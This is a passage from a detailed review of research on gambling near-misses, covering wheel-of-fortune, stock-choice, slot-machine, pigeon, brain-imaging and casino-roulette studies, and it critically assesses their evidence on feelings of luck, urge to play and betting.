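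The effects were about twice as large in the 2017 experiment, where the pointer could stop right beside a boundary. Compared with full misses 45 degrees away, near-wins lowered the luck ratings by 0.66 and near-losses raised them by 0.68. Winning ten times the bet raised them by 1.05 compared with winning nothing, so a near-loss increased the students' sense of luck about two-thirds as much as a real win did.

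Wohl and Enzle found no clear effect of near-wins on how lucky people felt, perhaps because most of their control group also thought first of a better result when asked how the spin could have turned out differently. A player who wins ten tokens on a wheel with a 70-token prize may think of the larger prize anyway, in which case a near-win adds little.

People may also enjoy near-wins while calling them unlucky. In the 2014 experiment, Wu and colleagues used electrodes to measure the activity of a cheek muscle involved in smiling and a brow muscle involved in frowning. Cheek activity rose by 3.5% after near-wins and 0.9% after full misses, while near-wins had no clear effect on brow activity. The researchers concluded that near-wins give some of the pleasure of winning. But cheek activity rose by 12% after real losses and only 8% after real wins, so it is a poor sign of pleasure by itself.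 The conclusion therefore depends on the lack of frowning, which is fairly weak evidence from 45 people.

### The next bet

The table compares near misses with full misses or, for the roulette experiment, with the control group. In the last row, the luck ratings cover only the students who saw the pointer move, but the bets cover all 104 students.

| Experiment | Luck after near-win | Luck after near-loss | Next bet after near-win | Next bet after near-loss |
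|---|---|---|---|---|
| One spin, then roulette (100 students; luck scored from 12 to 72) | −3.2, not reliable | +9.2 | −1.0 token, not reliable | +2.9 tokens |
| Eight segments, 2014 (45 students) | −0.31 | +0.29 | +1.0p, not reliable | −0.2p, not reliable |
| Four quarters, 2017 (51 students) | −0.66 | +0.68 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Four quarters, 2017 (104 students; bets from 10 to 90) | −0.85 | +0.87 | +2.6 | +0.5, not reliable |

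Near-losses made people feel luckier in all four experiments but raised the average bet in only one. In the last experiment, near-wins made people feel less lucky but bet slightly more, whereas they should have bet less if feelings of luck drove betting.

Real wins are even harder to reconcile with the idea. The students in the 2017 experiments felt luckiest after winning, but then they cut their bets. In the first experiment, they bet 7p less after a win than after winning nothing. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a win makes another win less likely. By contrast, *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (2025) reports that people who happened to guess more coin tosses correctly went on to take more risk. The results may differ because those people made the guesses themselves, while a computer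 spun the wheel.

The 2014 paper suggests two reasons why its results differed from Wohl and Enzle's. First, people who spin 120 times may get used to near misses, so that each one has less effect on the next bet. Second, Wohl and Enzle's players moved to a different game. A player who has just escaped a loss might think her luck will follow her to the roulette table, but that she is unlikely to escape again on the same wheel.

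The averages also hide the effect of which side of the jackpot or penalty the pointer stopped on. In the first 2017 experiment, after a near-win, students bet 9p more if the pointer had stopped just short of the jackpot than if it had just passed it. After a near-loss, they bet 6p more if the pointer had just passed the penalty than if it had stopped just short. These differences are large relative to the average bet of 45p. The luck ratings showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.2 and 0.4 points. The students in the second experiment who watched the pointer move also showed this pattern.

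Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between imagining that the pointer had moved further and imagining that it had stopped sooner. When the pointer leaves the penalty quarter, players also see themselves escape the penalty.

The layout of the wheel allows a simpler explanation. The pointer turns clockwise from the penalty through one blank quarter to the jackpot, then through the other blank quarter back to the penalty. Near-losses just past the penalty and near-wins just short of the jackpot are both in the first blank quarter, where the pointer is heading for the jackpot. The other two kinds of near miss are in the second, where it is heading for the penalty. Students may simply feel and bet better when the pointer is heading for the jackpot, even if it is still far away. Comparing full misses in the two blank quarters would test this, but Wu and colleagues analyse them together.

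### What changes without the spin

In the second 2017 experiment, half of the 104 students at a university in China saw a blank screen for four seconds instead of the moving pointer, and then saw where it had stopped. When students did not see the spin, near-losses raised luck ratings by only 0.23, and near-wins no longer reliably lowered them. The type of miss explained about 2% of the variation in these students' ratings, compared with 18% among students who saw the spin. Most of the effect on feelings of luck therefore seems to come from watching the pointer slow down.

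The differences between stopping short and passing through also shrank and were no longer reliable. Both explanations predict this, because a player who sees no movement has no push to add or undo and can't see which way the pointer is heading.

The small rise in bets after near-wins did not differ reliably between the two groups. Wu and colleagues also report an effect on bets within the group that saw no spin, but the statistics are probably a copying error, because they match those for feelings of luck exactly, apart from the rounded p-value.

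### Whether regret explains the feelings

The 51 students in the first 2017 experiment also did a separate task designed to measure regret and relief. They chose between two wheels 112 times, and each time could win or lose 70p or £2.10. After seeing their result, they saw what the other wheel would have given them and rated how pleased they were. A student who won 70p might be delighted if they would have lost £2.10 on the other wheel, but disappointed if they would have won £2.10. Wu and colleagues measured how steeply each student's pleasure rose with the difference between the two results.

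Students with steeper slopes also showed a bigger difference in how lucky they felt after near-losses and near-wins. The correlation was 0.47, though with 51 people the true figure could plausibly be from 0.22 to 0.66. This is useful evidence because the regret task had no near misses. It suggests that people who care about what another choice would have brought also care about what the pointer almost reached.

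But the correlation may arise simply because some people use more of a rating scale than others. A student who often answers 2 or 8 will have a steeper slope for pleasure and a larger gap in luck than one who stays between 4 and 6. In both experiments, students also felt luckier after a narrow win, when the pointer had almost left the jackpot quarter, than when it stopped in the middle, as the counterfactual account predicts. But this difference had no reliable correlation with the regret task.

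Wohl and Enzle looked for the mechanism more directly by classifying the first alternative that each player described. In their second experiment, players who had almost gone bankrupt mostly thought of worse results and also felt luckier. These group differences alone should have produced a correlation of about 0.4 between imagining a worse result and feeling lucky, but they report only 0.17. If that figure is right, players within the same group felt luckier when they imagined something better, which the counterfactual account does not predict.

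Near misses make people think about how the result could have been different. In *Trait self-responsibility modulates neural responses to near-miss loss*, Jin and Yin (2026) had 30 students stop a pointer by pressing a key, although the computer had already fixed the results. After narrow losses, the students agreed much more strongly than after clear ones that they would have won by pressing "a little faster or slower". But such thoughts could accompany the feeling of bad luck without causing it, and the correlation with regret can't rule this out. A stronger test would keep the spin and stopping point the same, assign some players to think about the missed result and others to a task that prevents this, and then compare their luck ratings and bets.

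### Sweat and the size of the missed outcome

Sweating is a measure of emotion that does not depend on how people use a rating scale. The 2015 paper reports the electrical conductivity of the skin on the students' fingers, which rises when they sweat. Sweating increased with the amount a student had won or lost, about three times as steeply for losses as for wins.

It also increased with the amount the student had narrowly missed. The slope was about 14% steeper for near-losses than for near-wins, which favours the version of prospect theory in which the reference point stays at zero and the player values the missed outcome separately. If the reference point moved, near-wins should have had the stronger effect.

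The support is modest, though. Sweat shows how strongly people react but not whether they feel good or bad, and the luck ratings showed no such imbalance. Wu and colleagues also had few near-wins with very large missed prizes, which may have distorted that slope. They left full misses out of the analysis, so it compares the two kinds of near miss only with each other. This omission matters because students also sweated more while choosing larger bets, and some of that reaction may have lasted until the wheel stopped.

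The students whose sweating rose most steeply with the size of their bets also tended to sweat most in response to larger missed losses. Wu and colleagues think that reactions to outcomes carry forward into later decisions. That is possible, but the correlation is between sweating at two moments, and it doesn't show that students who sweated after a near-loss then changed their next bet.

### Shares that narrowly win or lose

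The link between feelings and choices was stronger in a simulated stock market. Markman and Tetlock, in *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals* (2000), had 51 students choose between two companies four times, then watch a graph of both share prices over a year. The chosen share always started and finished at $50, while the other finished at $20 (a clear win), $80 (a clear loss), $49.50 (a narrow win) or $50.50 (a narrow loss). The students then divided an imaginary $1,000 between the two companies.

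Some students expected to discuss their results with the experimenter, others expected to justify how they had reached their decisions, and the rest knew that their decisions were confidential. The table shows how much they put into the share they had originally chosen, to the nearest $10.

| What students expected | Clear loss | Narrow loss | Narrow win | Clear win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential decisions | $300 | $360 | $780 | $850 |
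| To discuss results | $210 | $280 | $790 | $880 |
| To justify their reasoning | $350 | $480 | $520 | $870 |

Students whose decisions were confidential invested about $420 more after a narrow win than after a narrow loss, although the other share's final price differed by only a dollar. Among students who expected to justify their reasoning, the gap was only about $50. A careful investor would probably act more like the second group, since a dollar's difference is weak evidence about next year.

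Markman and Tetlock predicted that people who had to justify their reasoning would imagine the result that almost happened, while those judged on results would compare it with what did happen. Raters who read the students' comments found this pattern. Students who imagined the alternative more vividly also invested more after a narrow loss (correlation 0.45) and less after a narrow win (−0.48). The findings support Markman and McMullen's distinction between imagining and comparing more strongly because the pattern was predicted in advance.

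Unlike the result of a wheel spin, a company's performance last year may help predict its performance next year, so a change in investment is not necessarily a bias. The graphs also gave students a trend to follow, because the chosen share was catching up before a narrow loss and losing ground before a narrow win. Students who had to explain themselves may simply have studied the graph more carefully.

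### Near-wins when players don't know the odds

In *Gamblers or Investors?*, a working paper from LUISS University in Rome, Choirat, Di Cagno and Galliera (2015) tested 144 ordinary students. In each of 20 rounds, a student had ten tokens and decided how many to risk, either on a three-reel slot machine or on an investment that depended on three markets. Three bars or three rising markets tripled the tokens risked, and any other result left the student with a tenth of them. The chance of winning was one in eight, so on average students lost more than half of what they risked. The researchers counted a round as a near-win when the first two results were good and the third was bad.

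Near-wins raised the next stake by about half a token in a statistical model that allowed for the many stakes of zero. The estimate fell to 0.3 tokens once the model included earlier results and personal characteristics, and could then more easily have arisen by chance. The raw average stakes were almost the same, at 2.47 tokens after near-wins and 2.40 after other rounds. The effect was clearest among people who generally avoided risk. Choirat and colleagues found no significant difference between the slot machine and the investment.

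The students did not know the odds in these first 20 rounds, so they could have been learning from near-wins. Two bars out of three are some evidence that bars are common, and a student who concluded that three bars were fairly likely would not have made an obvious mistake. But in some sessions the researchers made near-wins more frequent without changing the chance of winning, which would have misled such a student.

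For another 20 rounds, 96 of the students knew that the chance of winning was one in eight, and near-wins no longer had a reliable effect on their stakes. The other 48 read only that a near-win does not change the chance of winning in later rounds, and near-wins still raised their stakes by about half a token in the model. We would expect this if students were using near-wins to estimate the odds, because the second group had read that the odds stayed the same but not what they were.

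## Slot-machine experiments: whether almost winning keeps people playing

How much a slot machine player loses can depend more on how long she plays than on how much she bets on the next spin. After a near-win, a player who keeps her bets the same but plays for another hour may lose far more than one who doubles a single bet and goes home. Researchers have measured five reactions to near-wins: how much players say they want to continue, how pleasant they find the result, how soon they start the next spin, how much they bet on it, and how long they keep playing once the machine stops paying.

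These reactions can occur separately. A tennis player who loses a set by two points may be furious and still want to play another. Gambling researchers call all of these reactions the "near-miss effect", so two researchers can disagree about whether the effect exists when they measured different things.

### Skinner's hypothesis

A reinforcer is anything that makes an animal or person more likely to repeat what they just did. Food works on a hungry dog without any training. If a trainer clicks a small device whenever she gives the dog a treat, the click alone will soon encourage it to sit, because it has become a conditioned reinforcer. Skinner thought a near miss on a slot machine, such as two bars and a lemon, was a conditioned reinforcer for the player.

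Skinner assumed that a signal becomes rewarding if it often appears together with the reward. Later experiments showed that the signal must also help the animal predict when the reward is coming. If a dog trainer clicked all day and handed out treats at random, the dog would have no reason to care about the click. A near-win is much like those clicks, since it doesn't help the player predict the next spin.

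When the first two reels of a slot machine stop on bars, the chance of winning that spin rises. In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, Jeffrey Pisklak, Joshua Yong and Marcia Spetch doubt that such a brief change in the odds could keep someone gambling.

Experiments with pigeons also count against Skinner's idea. Yong describes a 2017 study by Fortes, Case and Zentall in which pigeons chose between two simulated slot machines that paid out food equally often. On one machine, every loss began with two matching colours that could have led to food. On the other, losses used colours that never appeared in a win. The pigeons reliably preferred the machine without near-wins. Yong attributes this to the birds spending longer looking at promising colours on the near-win machine without getting more food, which made those colours a weaker signal of food.

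### Playing on after the wins stop

Most tests of Skinner's hypothesis use extinction. People play for a while on a machine that sometimes pays, then the researcher secretly stops the wins and counts how many more spins they play. If near-wins are rewarding, people who still see them should take longer to give up. The method keeps real wins from hiding the effect of near-wins, but near-wins may lose their appeal during the test because wins no longer accompany them.

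An early study of persistence, by Strickland and Grote in 1967, varied how often the winning symbol appeared on each reel. For half of the high-school students, it came up 70% of the time on the first reel, 50% on the second and 30% on the third. For the other half, the percentages were reversed. If the reels were independent, both groups won on about 10% of spins, but the first group saw two winning symbols followed by a losing one on about 25% of spins, compared with about 5% for the second group. More students in the first group chose to continue after the compulsory spins, but those who continued played about the same number of spins in both groups. Reid repeated the study twice in 1986 and found no reliable difference.

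The claim that near-wins prolong play most at a rate of about 30% comes from Kassinove and Schare (2001). They had three groups play 50 spins on a four-reel machine, with near-wins on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, then removed both wins and near-wins. The 30% group played another 10.3 spins on average, compared with 5.9 for the 15% group and 6.7 for the 45% group, differences of about 0.4 standard deviations. Kassinove and Schare suggested that the players with few near-wins had too little chance to connect them with winning, while those with many saw them too often without a win following.

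This result has several problems. The researchers never arranged for near-wins and wins to go together, so any connection between them was accidental. None of the three groups saw near-wins during the test, so it could not show whether they kept people playing. The averages may also depend on a few very persistent players. In the 30% group, the standard deviation was 11.5 spins, larger than the average. If the numbers had followed a bell curve, nearly a fifth of that group would have played fewer than zero spins. Pisklak and colleagues put this share at about a quarter.

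Other researchers have not found the same peak. In 2007, MacLin and colleagues offered gamblers three machines with those same near-win rates. People played most on the 45% machine, but the differences were not reliable. Ghezzi and colleagues ran three experiments and found an effect of the near-win rate in only one, where a rate of 66% had the largest effect. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* (2026) still repeats the 30% figure and the explanation for it. In the thesis, Yong asks whether researchers have been hunting "woozles", a word from *Winnie-the-Pooh* that social scientists use for claims that gain authority by repetition.

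Côté and colleagues (2003) made a better comparison. People first played 48 spins on a video lottery machine, including nine wins and 12 near-wins. After that nobody won, but one group still had near-wins on about a quarter of spins and the other had none. The group with near-wins played 33% longer. However, every win in the first 48 spins had come straight after a near-win. The chance of winning was therefore 75% on a spin after a near-win, compared with 19% on spins in general. Anyone who noticed this had a good reason to keep playing after a near-win, which a player in a casino doesn't have.

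### Unpleasant results that make people want another go

In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) asked players how they felt after each spin. Their machine had two reels with the same six pictures. On some rounds the player chose a picture on the left reel, and on others the computer chose. The right reel then spun, and the player won 50p if it stopped on the same picture. In a near-win, the picture stopped one position from the payline. Players won on one spin in six and had near-wins on two in six, as expected from a fair reel with six pictures.

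When the 40 volunteers had chosen the picture themselves, they found near-wins less pleasant than full misses but had a stronger wish to keep playing after them. The published test statistics imply that each difference was about 0.4 times the standard deviation of that difference across people. When the computer had chosen the picture, near-wins did not increase the volunteers' wish to keep playing.

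The chance of winning was the same whoever chose the picture. Clark and colleagues think players take a near-win as a sign that they are getting better at the game, but only if they had some part in the result. This would explain how an unpleasant result can be encouraging. A darts player who just misses the bullseye, for example, may be annoyed and still think the next throw will hit it.

Most of the increase came from spins on which the picture passed through the payline and stopped just beyond it. Players wanted to continue more after these spins than after spins on which the picture stopped just short, by about 0.4 standard deviations of a player's own ratings.

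Sharman, Aitken and Clark (2015), in *Dual effects of 'losses disguised as wins' and near-misses*, found that a near-miss could raise or lower the wish to continue, depending on where the picture stopped. Their 40 players used a three-reel machine and could hold matching pictures in place, then spin the last reel for a final chance to win. On a scale from 0 to 100, the wish to continue averaged 49 when the picture stopped just short of the payline, 45 after a full miss and 37 when it had just passed the payline. If the two kinds of near-miss were equally common, their combined average would be 43, slightly below that for full misses, which would hide the increase in one and the larger decrease in the other.

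In a 2012 experiment, Clark and colleagues also found that near-wins were most motivating when the reel stopped short. This fits the wheel-of-fortune results and the idea that it is easier to imagine adding a little movement than taking some away. But that idea can't explain why passing the payline was more motivating in the 2009 experiment. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result may be due to chance. It is also possible that players react differently when only one reel is moving from the start.

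Modern machines also have "losses disguised as wins", which are payouts smaller than the bet that come with a celebration. Half of Sharman and colleagues' players sometimes received 100 credits on a spin that cost 150. These players rated near-wins that stopped short of the payline 10 points more pleasant than those that passed it, while the gap for the other players was two points. Near-wins therefore still affect people when there are many other things to react to.

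### Forty-one studies, counted by result

Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, reviewed 41 studies of near-wins published between 1991 and 2015. The methods differed too much to combine the results into an average effect, so the reviewers counted how many studies found each result.

Nine studies reported that near-wins made people want to play or continue playing. The review doesn't report how many studies looked for this effect without finding it, so the proportion that found it is unknown. Of the nine studies that measured emotion, six found near-wins less pleasant or less rewarding than other results, two found no difference between near-wins and ordinary losses, and one found near-wins more pleasant than other losses when the reel stopped before the payline.

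The results for behaviour were more mixed. After a near-win, players waited longer before the next spin in one study, less time in another, and about the same time in a third. One study found larger bets, one found smaller bets, and one found no difference. Three studies found no effect on how many times people gambled, and three found that near-wins extended the session.

Barton and colleagues conclude that near-wins motivate continued play, and they think the evidence appears to justify a ban in Queensland, Australia, on deliberately designing machines to produce near-wins. Their review provides good evidence that players often say they want to continue, but weaker evidence that they do, because two of the three studies that found longer sessions are Kassinove and Schare's and Côté's. A regulator might still have other reasons for the ban, such as stopping manufacturers from misleading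 players about how often the jackpot symbols come up.

### Pigeons and students who saw no more wins

Pisklak and colleagues tested extinction again with a much simpler machine. Eight hungry pigeons pecked at a white circle, and three other circles then lit up one after another. Three red circles earned one second of access to food, which happened on 20% of pecks. On another 20%, only the first two circles were red, which was a near-win. On another 20%, only the last two were red, which the researchers called a far miss. After up to 15 sessions, the researchers replaced the wins with either extra near-wins or extra far misses. Each bird later repeated the experiment with the other kind of miss.

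The birds made an average of 613 pecks with extra near-wins and 784 with extra far misses. In a second version, with eight other birds, blue circles marked the places where a red one was missing. These birds pecked more with extra near-wins (678 times) than with extra far misses (573). Both differences were about half a standard deviation, and with so few birds either could easily be due to chance.

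The researchers then tested students, who started with 50 Canadian cents. Each play cost five cents and a win paid 40. Over the first 300 plays the students won 20% of the time, so they gained three cents per play on average and could reach $9.50. After that they could only lose money, but nobody told them. Of 296 students, 118 left before the wins stopped, even though staying would have earned them more. The researchers measured persistence in the other 178.

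Students who saw extra near-wins and students who saw extra far misses did not differ reliably in how many more times they played. The estimated difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, after a logarithmic adjustment to reduce the influence of the few who played for a very long time. The researchers calculated that the results were about 2.4 times as probable if near-wins had no effect as under the alternative they specified, which is only weak evidence for no effect.

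The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation most of the time, but it would miss a difference of 0.2 standard deviations about three times in four. Its result is therefore evidence against a strong effect on persistence but can't rule out a small one.

In a further pigeon experiment, the researchers taught eight more birds that one coloured circle meant food was coming and another meant it was not. About 99% of their pecks at these circles were at the food signal, although pecking it achieved nothing. When the food stopped, the birds kept working for about as long whether they saw the food signal after 80% of their pecks or after 20%. If even this signal did not prolong their efforts, extinction, as this test is called, may be a poor way to detect whether a signal is rewarding. Pisklak and colleagues use this result to question the earlier studies that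 found an effect, but it also makes their own failure to find one less informative.

Yong, whose thesis contains the same experiments, therefore also let people choose between options with and without near-wins. They showed no preference. Yong concludes that the effect is "unlikely to be a real behavioural phenomenon".

### Faster spins and larger bets

Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024), in *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling*, recruited people online to play a three-reel slot machine on which one spin in three was a near-win, with two matching symbols followed by a different one. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a favourable result and then present it as a prediction.

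*The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling* (Palmer, 2022) reports that 169 people in its first study were more motivated to continue after near-wins than after full misses. After near-wins in two other studies, 170 people started the next spin sooner and 172 people increased their next bet. All three results matched the predictions. The tests of motivation and speed were meant to repeat earlier findings, including those of Clark and colleagues in 2009.

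Contrary to the prediction, players rated near-wins as more pleasant than full misses, and a close repetition with 148 people found the same. This makes it hard to explain the faster play by frustration alone, because players who spun again quickly to get over a disappointment should have rated near-wins as less pleasant. Players may have believed they were getting better at the game, which could explain all four results, but none of the measures tested this belief directly.

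The kind of near-win may explain the difference from 2009. In some earlier work, players preferred near-wins that stopped short of the payline to those that passed it, so a different mixture of the two could change the average. The number of reels may also matter. Clark is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is less likely to come from researchers looking for the result they wanted.

With about 170 people, a difference of only 0.15 standard deviations between each person's reactions to near-wins and full misses would be statistically significant in a simple comparison. Palmer and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence that the effects exist than that they are large.

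### How both sets of results could be right

| | Pisklak and colleagues' students | Palmer and colleagues' players |
|---|---|---|
| People | 178 who played until the wins stopped | 148 to 172 in each study |
| Comparison | One group with extra near-wins, another with extra far misses | The same people after near-wins and after full misses |
| Measured | Number of plays after the wins stopped | Ratings, speed and next bet |
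| Result | No reliable difference; about 0.2 standard deviations | Stronger wish to continue, more pleasure, faster play and larger bets |

A near-win can make a player bet more on the next spin without making her play longer. Suppose a player has £20 and never wins. If she bets 20p a spin, she can play 100 spins. If a third of her spins are near-wins and she bets 30p after each of them, her average bet rises to 23.3p and she runs out of money after about 86 spins. Pisklak and colleagues could not have seen this effect because every play cost five cents.

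They also compared two groups that had near-wins during the test, one on 40% of plays and the other on 20%. The far misses that replaced the other near-wins also contained two red circles, so they may have seemed fairly close to a win too. Palmer and colleagues compared near-wins with full misses in the same person, which makes a small difference easier to find.

A near-win may also strengthen people's stated wish to continue without making them continue. In the 2016 scratch-card study *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, the players whose urge to gamble rose most after a near-win bought more cards. Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Scratch Card Near-Miss Outcomes Increase the Urge to Gamble*, repeated the research with a larger sample and a registered plan. Near-wins again increased the urge to gamble but did not affect whether people went on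 gambling. The link between urge and purchases in the 2016 study may exist because people who already want to gamble feel a stronger urge and also buy more cards, whether or not they have just had a near-win.

Yong's conclusion is therefore too broad given Palmer's results, because speed and bet size are forms of behaviour. But no one has shown convincingly that near-wins make people play longer on a machine where near-wins don't predict later results. Better evidence would come from an experiment that used a machine with random results, showed near-wins to only some players, and let everyone choose their bets and leave when they liked. Researchers could then record each player's time on the machine, number of spins and total money lost.

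Most of these experiments tested students or casual players, and the researchers often gave them small stakes to play with. In *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling*, from the University of Alberta, Pisklak encourages other researchers to test people with gambling problems. He adds that casinos have many other ways to keep people playing, so a machine without near-wins would not necessarily be safe.

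### Activity in the brain's reward regions

In 2009, Clark and colleagues had 15 more volunteers play their two-reel game in a scanner that measured blood flow in the brain, an indirect sign of activity. They first found the regions that responded more to wins than to other results. Two of these, the ventral striatum and the anterior insula, also responded more to near-wins than to full misses. The ventral striatum is involved in learning about rewards, and the anterior insula is involved in sensing the state of the body. People with a stronger insula response also scored higher on a questionnaire about mistaken gambling beliefs.

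The insula may help cause the wish to continue. Barton and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Clark and colleagues in which near-wins did not increase the wish to play in people with damage to the insula, but still did in people with damage to the amygdala, another region involved in emotion. This is stronger evidence than a scan because it shows what changes when the region no longer works properly.

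Chase and Clark (2010) found that gamblers with more severe problems had a stronger response to near-wins in the midbrain, which contains cells that release the chemical dopamine. Van Holst and colleagues (2014) linked more severe problems to a stronger response in the striatum and insula. These differences could help cause a gambling problem or result from years of gambling. They don't always appear in other measures. In a 2013 study by Dixon and colleagues, problem gamblers sweated about as much after near-wins as other people did.

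A brain region that responds to wins may also respond to other things, so scans showing it active after a near-win don't prove that the brain treats the near-win as a win. If, for example, the striatum became active after 80% of wins and 60% of surprising events that brought no reward, its activity would favour a win over an unrewarded surprise by only four to three. The insula is an even less specific sign, because it also responds to disgust, pain and the risk of losing money.

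A slowing reel can produce a response in the striatum even if the player doesn't feel that she has won. She expects to win as the matching picture approaches the payline, then loses that expectation when it stops in the wrong place. The striatum responds to results that are better or worse than expected. Brain scans measure blood flow, which changes over several seconds, so they can't easily separate the response to hope from the response to disappointment. *Dynamic expectations* (2023) describes experiments designed to track changes in expectation more closely, using people's bets and electrical recordings from the scalp. In half of the experiments, a match lost money instead of winning it, so players saw a possible loss approaching.

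Clark and colleagues' own results also count against treating activity in the striatum as a sign that people want to play on. The striatum responded to near-wins whether the player or the computer had chosen the picture. In the rating experiment, however, near-wins increased the wish to continue only when the player had chosen, so activity in the striatum was not enough by itself to produce that wish. The players also rated near-wins as less pleasant than full misses, which suggests that they did not experience near-wins as wins.

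Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity from the scalp fast enough to follow reactions within a fraction of a second. Gambling researchers mostly study two signals. Feedback-related negativity is a dip about a quarter of a second after a result, and many researchers think it marks a result worse than expected. The P300 is a rise that usually comes a little later and is larger when something attracts more attention or matters more to the person.

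Dores, Peixoto and colleagues (2024), in *Neurophysiological correlates of near-wins in gambling*, reviewed 15 EEG studies. Wins produced the largest P300, and in some studies near-wins produced a larger one than ordinary losses. The dip was deeper after ordinary losses than after near-wins in several studies, but similar after both in others. People with gambling problems had a larger P300 after near-wins than after losses, while other people's responses to the two were similar. Only three studies compared people with and without gambling problems, and Dores and colleagues found the methods too inconsistent to support a definite conclusion. A larger P300 would in any case suggest that near-wins hold people's attention, which both annoying and pleasant results can do.

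The response may also depend on whether people think the result was up to them. Jin and Yin had 30 students stop a moving pointer by pressing a key, and report that the brain's response to narrow losses varied with self-responsibility, a personality trait. This fits the 2009 experiment, in which choice also mattered, but differences in the students' brain responses don't show whether people who feel more responsible gamble for longer.

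### Learning to call a near-win a loss

If near-wins appeal to people partly because they seem like almost winning, teaching people to see them as losses might weaken that appeal. In 2009, Dixon and colleagues taught some people to connect an abstract symbol with both near-wins and the word "loss", and others to connect it with near-wins and the word "almost". The first group later rated near-wins as less like wins, though nobody had directly taught them that a near-win was a loss, while the second group rated them as more like wins. Because people may have given the ratings they thought the researchers wanted, Tan and colleagues measured choices in 2015 and found that people who had learned "almost" were more likely to choose a machine with near-wins.

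Grant and Provost (2025), in *Derived Relations and Attentional Bias for Near-Misses in Slot Machines*, used similar training and tracked people's eyes. Before and after the training, 24 recreational gamblers played a simulated slot machine with $100 in virtual credits. Each game had 132 spins, of which 18 were wins, 36 near-wins and 78 other losses. The screen showed the word "spinning" for a second, then a still picture of the result for two seconds. After the training, near-wins drew the gaze of the "loss" group less than that of the "almost" group.

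The comparison doesn't establish that learning "loss" helped. Learning "almost" might instead have made near-wins more interesting to the other group, and the study had no untrained group to check this. Other experiments show that people look longer at things for many reasons, so a shorter look doesn't necessarily mean a weaker wish to bet. The players also risked none of their own money and never saw a reel slow down as it approached the payline, which may be when a near-win has most of its effect.

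Nastally and Dixon (2012) had tried something similar with people who had serious gambling problems. After viewing slides about near-wins and doing mindfulness exercises, these people rated near-wins as less close to winning. The ratings don't show whether they gambled less. To find out, researchers could teach the new label to regular gamblers and compare their losses over the following months with those of an untrained group.

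## Records of real bets, matches and applications that narrowly failed

People in gambling experiments usually play for small sums and know somebody is studying them. Casinos, sports leagues and funding agencies keep records of what people did when they had more at stake. But researchers who use these records can't choose who nearly wins, so they have to find a fair comparison within the records.

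### One night of casino roulette

Sundali and colleagues obtained a printout from five computer terminals at a casino in northern Nevada, covering 401 spins on a night in 2006. The game was rapid roulette, in which a croupier spins a real wheel while players bet on touch screens. The terminals did not record who was playing, so the researchers used changes in the cash balance to work out when one player replaced another. They estimated that there were 36 players, half of whom played 19 spins or fewer. Assuming that players sometimes took longer breaks would have lowered the estimate to 28.

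Sundali and colleagues counted neighbours on both the wheel and the betting table, so the neighbours of 13 include 1 on the wheel and 14 on the table. The players could see the ball bouncing but probably not the exact slot where it settled, so they may have noticed near misses on the table more often than those on the wheel.

The researchers estimated whether each player was more or less likely to place a bet if it included a neighbour of the last winning number. They allowed for favourite numbers, because a typical player's odds of placing a bet were about 19 times higher if she had also placed it on the previous spin. Of the 30 players they could analyse, 20 were less likely to bet on the neighbours and ten were more likely. Five of the decreases and four of the increases were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce one or two significant results in total.

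Overall, the players placed 5.6% of the possible bets that included a neighbour and 6.4% of the others, which suggests a slight tendency to avoid neighbours. Some players differed greatly from this average. One player's odds of placing a bet fell by 28% when it included a neighbour, while another's rose by 79%.

The nine results are weaker evidence for opposite reactions than they appear. Three of the five players who significantly avoided neighbours reduced their odds by an estimated 5% or less, and none of them played more than 15 spins. A change that small is indistinguishable from chance over so few spins, so these three results are probably mistakes. One of the four positive results has the same problem. Excluding these four leaves five players, two of whom played only five spins each.

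Another problem is that the analysis counts a neighbour of the winning number as a near-win whether or not the player had bet on it. Suppose 13 wins when a player's only chip is on 30. She has not had a near-win, but if she avoids 14 on the next spin, the analysis treats this as a reaction to one. She may instead believe that the ball won't land in the same area twice, which is a form of the gambler's fallacy. A better test would compare how often she bets on 14 after losing a bet on it with how often she does so after a spin when she had no money on it.

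Sundali and colleagues also found no evidence that players with more frequent near-wins played more spins or placed more bets. They had data on about 36 players, so they could have detected only a fairly strong relationship.

How often a roulette player has near-wins also depends on how she bets. In *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, King-Parker and Sharman ran 2,000 computer-simulated spins for each of 11 betting strategies. Two strategies that bet only or mainly on large groups of numbers never produced a near-win, while one that scattered ten chips on single numbers produced near-wins on 64% of spins. In a real casino, people who scatter their chips may also be more experienced or have more money, and either could affect how long they play.

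The simulation used a narrower definition of a near-win than the casino study. It left out numbers that touch the winning number only diagonally on the table, so a bet on 11 when 13 wins would not count. Two studies of the same spins could therefore report different numbers of near-wins.

### What online accounts leave out

Online casinos can record every bet a customer makes, which would give researchers far more data than a printout from one night. Most research using these records has focused on identifying gamblers at risk. Delfabbro, Parke and Catania (2023), in *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, reviewed 58 publications and found only one mainly about the risks of particular products.

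Some studies follow people from one bet to the next. *Winning and losing in online gambling* (Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues, 2022) used more than 10 million rounds of an online game to examine when people stopped, how much they staked and how fast they played after wins and losses. *Multidimensional Loss Chasing among Online Gamblers* (Edson, Louderback and colleagues, 2025) used bet size, chosen odds and the time between bets to measure sports bettors' attempts to win back losses.

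No study of online accounts from 2024 to 2026 appears to have measured reactions to near-wins directly. For slot machines, researchers would need to know where the reels stopped on each spin, because they can't tell a near-win from a full miss using only stakes and payouts.

### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

Outside gambling, researchers often study narrow failures with a regression-discontinuity design, which compares people just below and just above a cutoff. Suppose a university gives a scholarship to everyone who scores at least 70 in an exam. Students who score 69 are probably about as able as students who score 70, and the difference could be one lucky guess. If the students with 70 do much better later, the scholarship is a likely reason. Comparing all the students who got the scholarship with all those who didn't would be misleading, because those who got it are better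 students on average.

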